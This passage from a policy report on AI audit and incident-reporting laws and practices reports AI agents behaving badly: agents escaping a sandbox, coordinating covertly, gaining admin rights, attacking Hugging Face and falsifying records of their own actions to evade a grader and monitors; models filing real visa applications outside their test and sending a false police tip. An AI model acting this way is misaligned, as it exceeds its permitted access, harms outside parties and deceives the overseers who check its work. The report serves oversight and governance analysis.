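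A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs about $1 million, so the first penalty could be no more than the company saved by skipping the audit. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

### California, New York and Virginia

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they have incorporated national and international standards (California Governor's Office, 2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration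 Center*).

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the thinking behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. The approach suits a field where nobody yet knows the right rules. But the law gives the state few ways to verify companies' claims, and Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluations and get enough information about serious incidents.

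California has twice come close to requiring audits. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required leading developers to undergo one every year, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also required yearly audits, but delayed their start to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement before the bill passed.

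In 2026 California began to regulate AI auditors through two new laws, which Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the outside bodies that would check developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

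California has rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire one, while Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors. The two approaches would complement each other, because Illinois audits must follow "generally accepted" standards, which do not yet exist for frontier AI, and California's working groups could write them.

Virginia's HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

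New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to align it more closely with California's SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the act with SB 53 and parts of the EU AI Act as laws that rely mostly on developers' own assessments and disclosures.

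### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

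A Code of Practice sets out the details, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta declined. The evaluators mainly test the model, whereas an Illinois auditor will check whether the company follows its own rules.

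Signatories to the Code have two days to file a first incident report for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

### Why didn't OpenAI have to report the breach to California?

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, as the text on Counsel Stack shows. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of event:

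- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
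- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception.

The attack on Hugging Face clearly involved a loss of control, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It therefore doesn't qualify as any of the first three kinds of event, which all require actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

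It is harder to say whether the deception clause applies. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Some of the agents falsified records of their own actions, which looks like an attempt to get around monitoring. But most of the concealment was aimed at an automated grader, and the state would also have to show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe.

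Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". At the time, the public did not know many of the details that bear on the deception clause, because OpenAI did not publish its technical report until August 26. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said in December that it was still "unclear" whether the breach qualified.

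Even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the incident, the report would have achieved little. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 19, the report would have been due on August 3, almost two weeks after the company told the public. The report would also have been exempt from California's public records law, according to Sidley's summary of the act, and SB 53 would not have required an investigation.

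SB 53 did not cover the other incidents of the summer either, according to Mission Local. These included unauthorized access by agents from Anthropic and Meta, and the reported hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May. The state attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach without needing an incident report.

#### What notice to the EU did

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. The Commission can ask for documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but it decides whether to use these powers. It also could not enforce the EU rules until August 2, about two weeks after OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. GovAI points out that the rules require neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. By contrast, when an airline notifies the NTSB of a crash, the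 NTSB always investigates and publishes a report.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the administration's AI task force agreed with the companies in December. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

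These companies could have outside auditors a full year before Illinois requires any. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under the accord. A promise to "hire an external auditor" could also mean anything from a few weeks of document review to years of close inspection. Anthropic might be able to count an evaluator it already has. The accord's value will depend on whom the companies hire and how much they let those auditors see and publish.

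### The bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward in July. It sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on it and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The bill would explicitly give the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents.

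A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts about five companies in this tier. It praises the bill for applying the basic duties to developers with no revenue, whom an earlier draft left out. However, the upper tiers still require both revenue and spending, so a start-up that spent $10 billion on a model and sold nothing would have to report incidents but would not need an auditor.

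#### Is the framework good enough?

The IVO would do what the Illinois auditor need not do, and judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill calls them adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Read literally, if *B* is the expected benefit and *H* the harm a catastrophe would do, the chance of a catastrophe has to stay below

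*B*/*H*.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The limit on the chance of catastrophe is then 2%. One honest IVO could easily put the chance at 1% and pass the developer while another put it at 3% and failed it, because nobody can currently estimate such a probability that precisely. Still, a developer could no longer pass just by writing a weak framework and following it.

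The bill also makes it harder for a developer to influence the IVO's report, though the developer would still choose its own IVO. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If a model changed enough to invalidate an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that. It could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't make. This gives the IVO a good reason to report faults. But the IVO could be sued over a catastrophe only for willful misconduct. Liability for gross negligence would suit auditors better.

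The IVO system would take a long time to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the Commerce Department issued the first license at the end of that year, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to retain an IVO. The first assessment might not arrive until mid-2029.

#### Faster incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. On July 4, OpenAI's staff found that agents had gained administrator rights on an internal service. The bill does not define loss of control, but if this counted, a report would have been due on July 7. OpenAI resumed its tests that day, and the main attack on Hugging Face began four days later. A report would have informed the government before the main attack, though the government might not have acted in time.

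After an incident, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment by an IVO. The department could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that failed to hire its auditor or IVO could owe up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day delay could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Congress has not passed the bill. Lawmakers have to reintroduce any bill still pending when the new Congress begins on January 3.

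#### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only if it first showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI developers, and government power to block risky training.

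Congress may also consider a review board for cyber and AI incidents, which would investigate after the event and not replace audits.

### California's Assure Act

In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7 to try to close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. According to her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the summer's losses of control. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not just before release.

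The bill would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers, defined as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. It is the only current measure that would take the choice of outside evaluator away from the developer, as the Gujarat experiment did. The bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. Such an order could have required OpenAI to release records that it chose to withhold.

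### The measures side by side

| Status | Measure | Who is covered | What outsiders check | Who may do it | Incident reports | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with extra duties (including the audit) for large ones | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework | A competent third party with no financial interest | Within 72 hours; mostly only if someone is harmed | Reports 2027; audits 2028 |
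| Enacted | California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | No audit required | Not applicable | Within 15 days; mostly only if someone is harmed | January 2026 |
| Enacted | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors and IVOs | No audit required | Registered auditors | None | Passed in 2026; standards not yet written |
| Enacted | Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | A study of how to license IVOs | To be decided | None | Possible bill in 2027 |
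| Enacted | New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No audit required | Not applicable | Within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Enacted; Code voluntary | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | The model's risks, under the Code | Qualified independent evaluators | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Voluntary | White House accord | Six companies | Model safety, in general terms | An external auditor | None in the December deadlines | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |
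| Proposed | FRONTIER Act | Three tiers of developer | Compliance; for the largest, also whether safeguards are adequate | A third party with no financial interest; a licensed IVO for the largest | Within 72 hours, including loss of control without injury | Compliance audits one year after passage |
| Proposed | California Assure Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Oversight from inside large developers | Evaluators the state assigns | Within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at risk | Introduced December 2026 |

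All three US state laws on AI developers set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations and for a large developer at $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois has a shorter deadline than California for reporting critical safety incidents but defines them in the same terms, so the Hugging Face breach would not have been reportable there either.

### Do mandatory audits protect the public or large companies?

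Supporters want outside checks in place before a disaster. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, says it puts safeguards in place ahead of "a preventable catastrophe", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that California could already have begun to set up mandatory audits if SB 1047 had become law. Mandatory audits would also cover companies that would never volunteer for one. OpenAI could keep its safeguards out of METR's inquiry because the inquiry was voluntary, but a developer in Illinois will not be able to exclude its framework from a required audit.

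FMG describes the audit requirement as contentious among some industry groups. One objection is that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than their challengers, so the rules protect them from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term in November to describe Amodei's plan.

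Audit fees are a weak basis for this objection. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.2% of that revenue, and a company with $50 billion 0.002%. Even 0.2% is unlikely to keep a serious competitor out of the market, though staff time would add to the cost, perhaps considerably. Smaller companies would be exempt from the Illinois audit rule. OpenAI's leaders also opposed SB 1047, which counts against the theory that big developers want mandatory audits to keep rivals out, although they have called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach.

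A more serious worry is that large companies will shape what auditors check. Illinois requires frameworks to address "industry-consensus best practices", and the biggest developers have the most say in what those are. They could also hire most of the few qualified auditors, making it harder for a growing rival to find one within the 90 days allowed. The FRONTIER Act's test might favor them too, because it allows more risk for models that bring more benefit. If a large company's model were allowed a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a rival's model that could do the same harm but brought a tenth of the benefit would be allowed only 0.2%. A regulator could avoid this by setting the same risk limit for every developer.

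When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he made nearly the opposite objection, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Every size threshold has this problem, because developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power. The FRONTIER Act would make it worse, because the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Exemptions that protect small companies from the cost of audits would then leave increasingly capable models unaudited.

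Companies also complain about conflicting state rules, and Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said that regulation belongs at the federal level. One national standard would be simpler, but it could also let companies escape stricter state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state and local laws on AI model development for three years.

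Illinois law offers a better answer to the patchwork of state rules. It lets a developer comply with federal rules instead, but only if those rules require incident reports and independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. Congress could likewise override a state's audit requirement only once an equally strict federal one is in force. That would give large companies a single set of rules without depriving the public of audits.

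## How should outside bodies work alongside a developer's own duties?

Illinois will soon require outside audits, and several companies have promised to hire auditors before then. Whatever these auditors do, the developer should remain responsible for designing its systems safely, monitoring them, stopping a dangerous run, and responding first when something goes wrong.

The engineer on duty has to be able to end a run herself, mainly because the agents could do a lot in the time it takes to reach an outsider. Suppose 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board in the OpenAI breach, each take one action every ten seconds. They would take 216,000 actions during a half-hour search for an outsider with the authority to stop them.

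She also has to see what the agents are doing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. AI monitors are probably unavoidable, but adding more can help less than expected. Two monitors that each miss 10% of incidents will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but may still miss 10% if both run on the same model and have the same blind spots.

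Poor monitoring also makes it harder to decide to stop a system. Japan AISI, a government institute for AI safety, warns that if a company cannot tell how far an incident has spread, it may suspend far more than it needs to. Staff will hesitate to stop one agent if they know that doing so means stopping the whole service.

Design should stay inside the company for a different reason. An outsider who made the design decisions could no longer judge them independently.

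### Why a passed audit should not excuse a failure

A developer that cites a clean audit report after an accident is relying on limited evidence. The auditor saw only a sample, on one date, and much of what she read described how the system was supposed to work. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, points out that documents show intended designs, which limits what a reviewer can learn about performance under stress. The developer sees its systems every day and may know about problems the auditor had no chance to find.

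Reducing a developer's liability because it passed an audit would also weaken its reason to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents $4 million of expected damage a year, so a company that has to pay for its accidents should buy it. If a passed audit protected the company from three quarters of the damages, the safeguard would save the company only $1 million a year, giving it a financial reason to go without.

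The counterargument is that companies have less reason to volunteer for an audit if they get no credit for it. It is also somewhat unfair to punish a developer for a fault that competent outsiders missed. A reasonable compromise is to let courts treat a clean audit as evidence of care on the points the auditor examined, unless the developer withheld information or changed the system afterward.

### What must be ready before an investigator arrives?

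In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while developers train and test AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for advanced AI. The document groups the practices into five stages, which the OpenAI breach illustrates.

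| Stage | Practices | The OpenAI breach |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organization ready | Agents in separate tests could leave each other messages on a shared service |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors | Agents reached the internet on July 8, three days before the main attack, but OpenAI learned of the attack only on July 19 |
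| Respond | Collect, keep and analyze evidence; shut down the activity | OpenAI saved the service's storage on July 4, but did not copy the main message board until July 20 |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet a day later |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public | The two companies connected their investigations only after OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials |

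Most of the technical controls are ordinary security measures. Developers should give agents only the access a task needs, discard infrastructure after one use, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway. The advice to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any remaining weaknesses is less ordinary. The agencies also want developers to test the controls with both human and AI attackers before relying on them.

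The organizational practices matter more to an investigator. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set criteria and severity scores for incidents in advance, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call team advised that the test could continue. A written rule that any communication between supposedly separate agents must be reported to a senior manager might have changed the decision that day.

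*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the later practices, which cover evidence, call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, root-cause analysis and an after-action report. Containing an incident can destroy the evidence these require, because engineers under pressure will want to wipe and rebuild a compromised machine. A developer could practice containment and evidence preservation in one drill. Staff would have an hour to stop an agent and save the records, and then a colleague who had not been there would try to work out from those records what had happened.

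Johnson reports that under the guidance, executives should also be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. That makes sense for restarts, but a pause should not have to wait for an executive, since an unnecessary pause usually does much less harm than a late one.

The agencies leave two gaps. They want developers to score severity but leave common severity scores to future work, so two companies may rate the same incident differently. Their definition of a control incident also excludes any act that an attacker caused, for example by planting instructions on a web page. The distinction is useful for research, but the engineer on duty often won't know whether an attacker was involved. Developers should therefore run one response process for both kinds of event and classify them later.

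### Three handoffs

#### An audit finding becomes a corrective action

Suppose an auditor finds that one research team runs agents through a tool with no monitor, although the developer has promised to monitor every run. The auditor records the promise, the evidence and how many runs were affected. The developer then chooses the fix, names the person responsible and sets a date. Until then, it either switches the tool off or restricts what agents can do with it.

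The auditor can explain what would satisfy her, but she should not design the fix, because she has to judge it afterward. When the developer reports that it has finished, she samples runs made since the change and looks for the same gap elsewhere. For example, connecting an unmonitored tool to the monitor doesn't fix the cause if any team can still set up a new tool without telling anyone.

The developer may disagree with a finding or decide that a fix costs too much. Its decision not to act should go to the board, and the audit's public summary should mention it. Otherwise a finding can stay open for years without anyone openly refusing to act on it.

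#### A quality alert becomes a reportable incident

A model that Anthropic was testing had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode itself, as Hoefer describes.

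A quality team might treat a page that fails to load in a test as an everyday fault and simply repair it, but checking what the agent did next may reveal an incident. The team therefore needs a question it can answer quickly, such as whether the agent acted outside its assigned environment or permissions. If nobody can answer within a few hours, the team should escalate the case anyway. The final decision on reporting should rest with someone whose release date does not depend on it.

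Until recently, official definitions of an incident didn't help much. In March, Anthropic and Microsoft both said in filings that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm (summarized in Technology Policy Institute, 2026). Those definitions treat a computer system as the target of an attack. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or human oversight, even if it affects nobody outside. The visa applications appear to fit this definition, but California's law would almost certainly not have required a report of them, since nobody was hurt.

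Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. Police criticized the delay, most of which came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have cut at most a couple of weeks from a delay of more than two months. Such a deadline also gives developers with poor monitoring more time, because they discover incidents later. Auditors should measure how long a developer takes to detect incidents as well as how long it takes to report them.

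A developer can share some information before it has decided whether an event is reportable. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body, from information sharing, which goes on continually among developers, researchers and governments. For example, a developer could warn others the same day about test pages that fail to load. The formal reporting process is still being developed. In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned a senior official at the Department of War to design the process.

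#### A recommendation becomes an audit criterion

Suppose an investigator finds that agents could have edited their own logs, and recommends that the developer keep a copy beyond the agents' reach. The recommendation applies only to that developer. To turn it into an audit criterion, someone has to make it general enough for other companies and precise enough to check. For example, an auditor could check that an agent with administrator rights on the test system cannot alter or delete any of 100 planted entries in the copy, whereas "protect the logs" would be too vague.

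A standards body should make that decision, after hearing from the investigator, auditors and developers. California's planned working groups on verification could do it. If investigators wrote the criteria, they might later have to investigate an accident that their own criterion had failed to prevent. In Illinois, auditors check each developer against the developer's own framework, so the new criterion would have the most effect once developers had added it to their frameworks.

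Criteria also need a review date. People have a reason to add a check after each accident, but hardly anyone gets credit for removing one. For example, a requirement to read models' written reasoning might have been valuable in early 2026 but could become nearly useless if newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### Who leads, who assists and who decides?

No law fully sets out which jobs belong to the developer and which to outside bodies. The division below leaves urgent decisions to the developer and gives outside bodies final authority over their own findings.

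| Stage | Leads | Assists | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Developer | Outside evaluators | Developer |
| Checks on each release | Developer | Quality-control body | Either can hold the release |
| Audit | Auditor | Developer, with access and factual corrections | Auditor |
| Corrective action | Developer | Auditor, who explains the finding | Developer chooses the fix; auditor decides when to close the finding |
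| Stopping a dangerous run | Engineer on duty | Anyone who sees a problem, including outsiders | Engineer on duty |
| First response and reporting | Developer's incident team | Affected companies | A safety executive, within the law's deadlines |
| Investigation | Independent investigator | Developer, affected companies and earlier auditors, as sources of evidence | Investigator |
| Restart | Developer | Auditor or investigator, who comments on the containment | A named executive, or the regulator if it ordered the stop |
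| New audit criterion | Standards body | Investigators, auditors and developers | Standards body |

The restart row is the most debatable. An outsider with a veto could have prevented OpenAI's restart on July 7, but might also keep a harmless test shut down for weeks, because she would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for useful research. After a serious incident, a good compromise would be to require a written outside opinion before the restart. The executive could overrule it, but would have to explain why if things went wrong.

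### Should an auditor also give advice?

An evaluator who helps a developer build its monitoring system will find it awkward to report a year later that the system doesn't work. This is the reason to separate advice from auditing, as certifiers of management systems already must.

The case against separation is that good advice is scarce and most useful early. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of test methods are most valuable while the developer can still refine the design, and that reviews of a whole safety argument work best when reviewers and developers exchange several rounds of comments. An expert in biological weapons who spots a flaw in a test should be free to point it out before the audit. The federal practices also encourage developers to "partner" with independent auditors and evaluators, which suggests a fairly close relationship.

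The Forum's own categories suggest which jobs to keep separate. The same organization could confirm the developer's work in one part of the company and design tests in another, but it should not confirm the results of a test it designed. Auditors could still explain what is wrong with a safeguard and leave designing its replacement to others. If experts are so scarce that one has to do both jobs, the audit report should list the advice that expert gave, and a second team should check the parts the advice covered.

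### Should one body both assess and investigate a company?

By the end of 2026, METR had tested Anthropic's monitoring, reviewed its risk reports, estimated how fast its research was accelerating and placed six people inside the company. It had signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, one of which dates from January, before METR published its assessment of four developers in May. An investigator might well ask whether that assessment should have found the incident. The answer is probably no, because METR relied on the companies to disclose private incidents, but METR is the wrong organization to judge its own assessment.

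A similar difficulty arose at OpenAI. In May, METR concluded that agents at the four companies could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. In July, agents at OpenAI cooperated for days before the company understood what was happening. This is consistent with METR's conclusion, because OpenAI was not yet actively investigating. But somebody should ask whether the May report gave readers too much reassurance. Two of the three people who examined the breach in August, Wijk and colleagues, worked for METR. Their terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, so they did not have to address that question.

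Aviation separated its investigator from its regulator to avoid this situation. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on METR, Redwood and a few similar groups, both to test their models and to respond to incidents, and ask why the developers don't use established security companies. These companies know how to trace a break-in but have less experience working out why a model attempted one, and many sell other services to the same developers.

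For now, full separation would probably make investigations worse, because a new team would have to learn how such agents behave while the evidence aged.

Assessors could reduce the conflict by investigating incidents only at developers they don't assess. If two capable organizations covered four developers, each could assess two and investigate incidents at the other two. Neither would review its own assessments, but the public would lose the kind of comparison across all four that METR produced in May. Where this arrangement is impossible, the assessor could lend staff to an investigation led by someone else and answer questions about its earlier work as a witness. It should at least disclose that work at the start of the report and let another organization write the part about it.

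### Evaluators with a permanent desk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators inside the company, and Nolan (2026) describes their access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a sentence Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. An evaluator who is there every day can see what the company left out, and may also hear about a risky plan while there is still time to change it.

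The usual objection to placing an independent evaluator inside a developer is that she will become friends with the people she has to criticize. A less familiar problem is that she may become involved in the decisions she is there to evaluate. If she sits in the meeting where managers decide to restart a test and says nothing, they can later say that the independent evaluator had no objection. Engineers may also be less careful because they assume she is watching. After an accident, she would be a witness to the decision and possibly one of the people who missed the warning.

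Periodic visits would avoid most of these problems, but evaluators would see what the company had prepared for them. It makes more sense to keep evaluators inside the company and limit their role. An embedded evaluator should have no operational duties, so that nobody can count her as one of the safeguards. The contract should state that her presence at a meeting never amounts to approval. If she sees an immediate danger, she should be able to raise it with the engineer on duty, the board and her own organization without asking permission. Colleagues who work elsewhere could decide the published conclusions, and no evaluator should investigate an accident that happened while she was embedded at the company.

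The contract should also cover how the arrangement ends. If a developer can withdraw "permanent" access at short notice, it has a good deal of influence over evaluators who want to stay. A long notice period, and a right for evaluators to publish why they left, would discourage the developer from withdrawing access.

### Evidence that prosecutors and litigants want

A candid incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would value the same facts. The federal practices are voluntary guidance and cannot change a developer's legal liability, so a developer that follows them carefully may be producing evidence for a case against itself.

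Legal inquiries can run alongside a safety investigation, as they did after the OpenAI breach. An engineer facing several inquiries at once may say as little as possible to anyone, including the safety investigators, who only want to prevent a repeat.

Safety investigators need to keep their interviews separate from legal cases. But complete separation would be unfair to injured people, and it could let a developer hide an embarrassing document by giving it to the investigator and then claiming the law protects it.

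A rule like England's safe space for health investigations would be a good compromise, because it protects interviews but not the original records. A prosecutor who wants an engineer's account would have to interview her separately, with the usual legal safeguards.

Everyone involved needs the same logs. An independent custodian could hold one verified copy and give each authority the parts it has a legal right to see. The developer would not have to answer the same demand from each authority, and there would be less reason to suspect that the prosecutor and the safety investigator had received different versions.

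A developer's own lawyers cause a related problem. OpenAI says it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement so they can claim legal privilege over an investigation's findings. Companies are entitled to confidential legal advice, but they should have engineers write a plain record of events for the safety investigation and keep the lawyers' analysis in a separate document. Lawyers could check the record for errors but should not soften it.

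If the evidence points to a deliberate crime, prosecutors may need to interview some witnesses first. Meanwhile, the safety investigation should continue examining the logs and the model. It should also publish urgent recommendations without waiting for a trial, because a criminal case can take years and another developer may be about to run the same kind of test.
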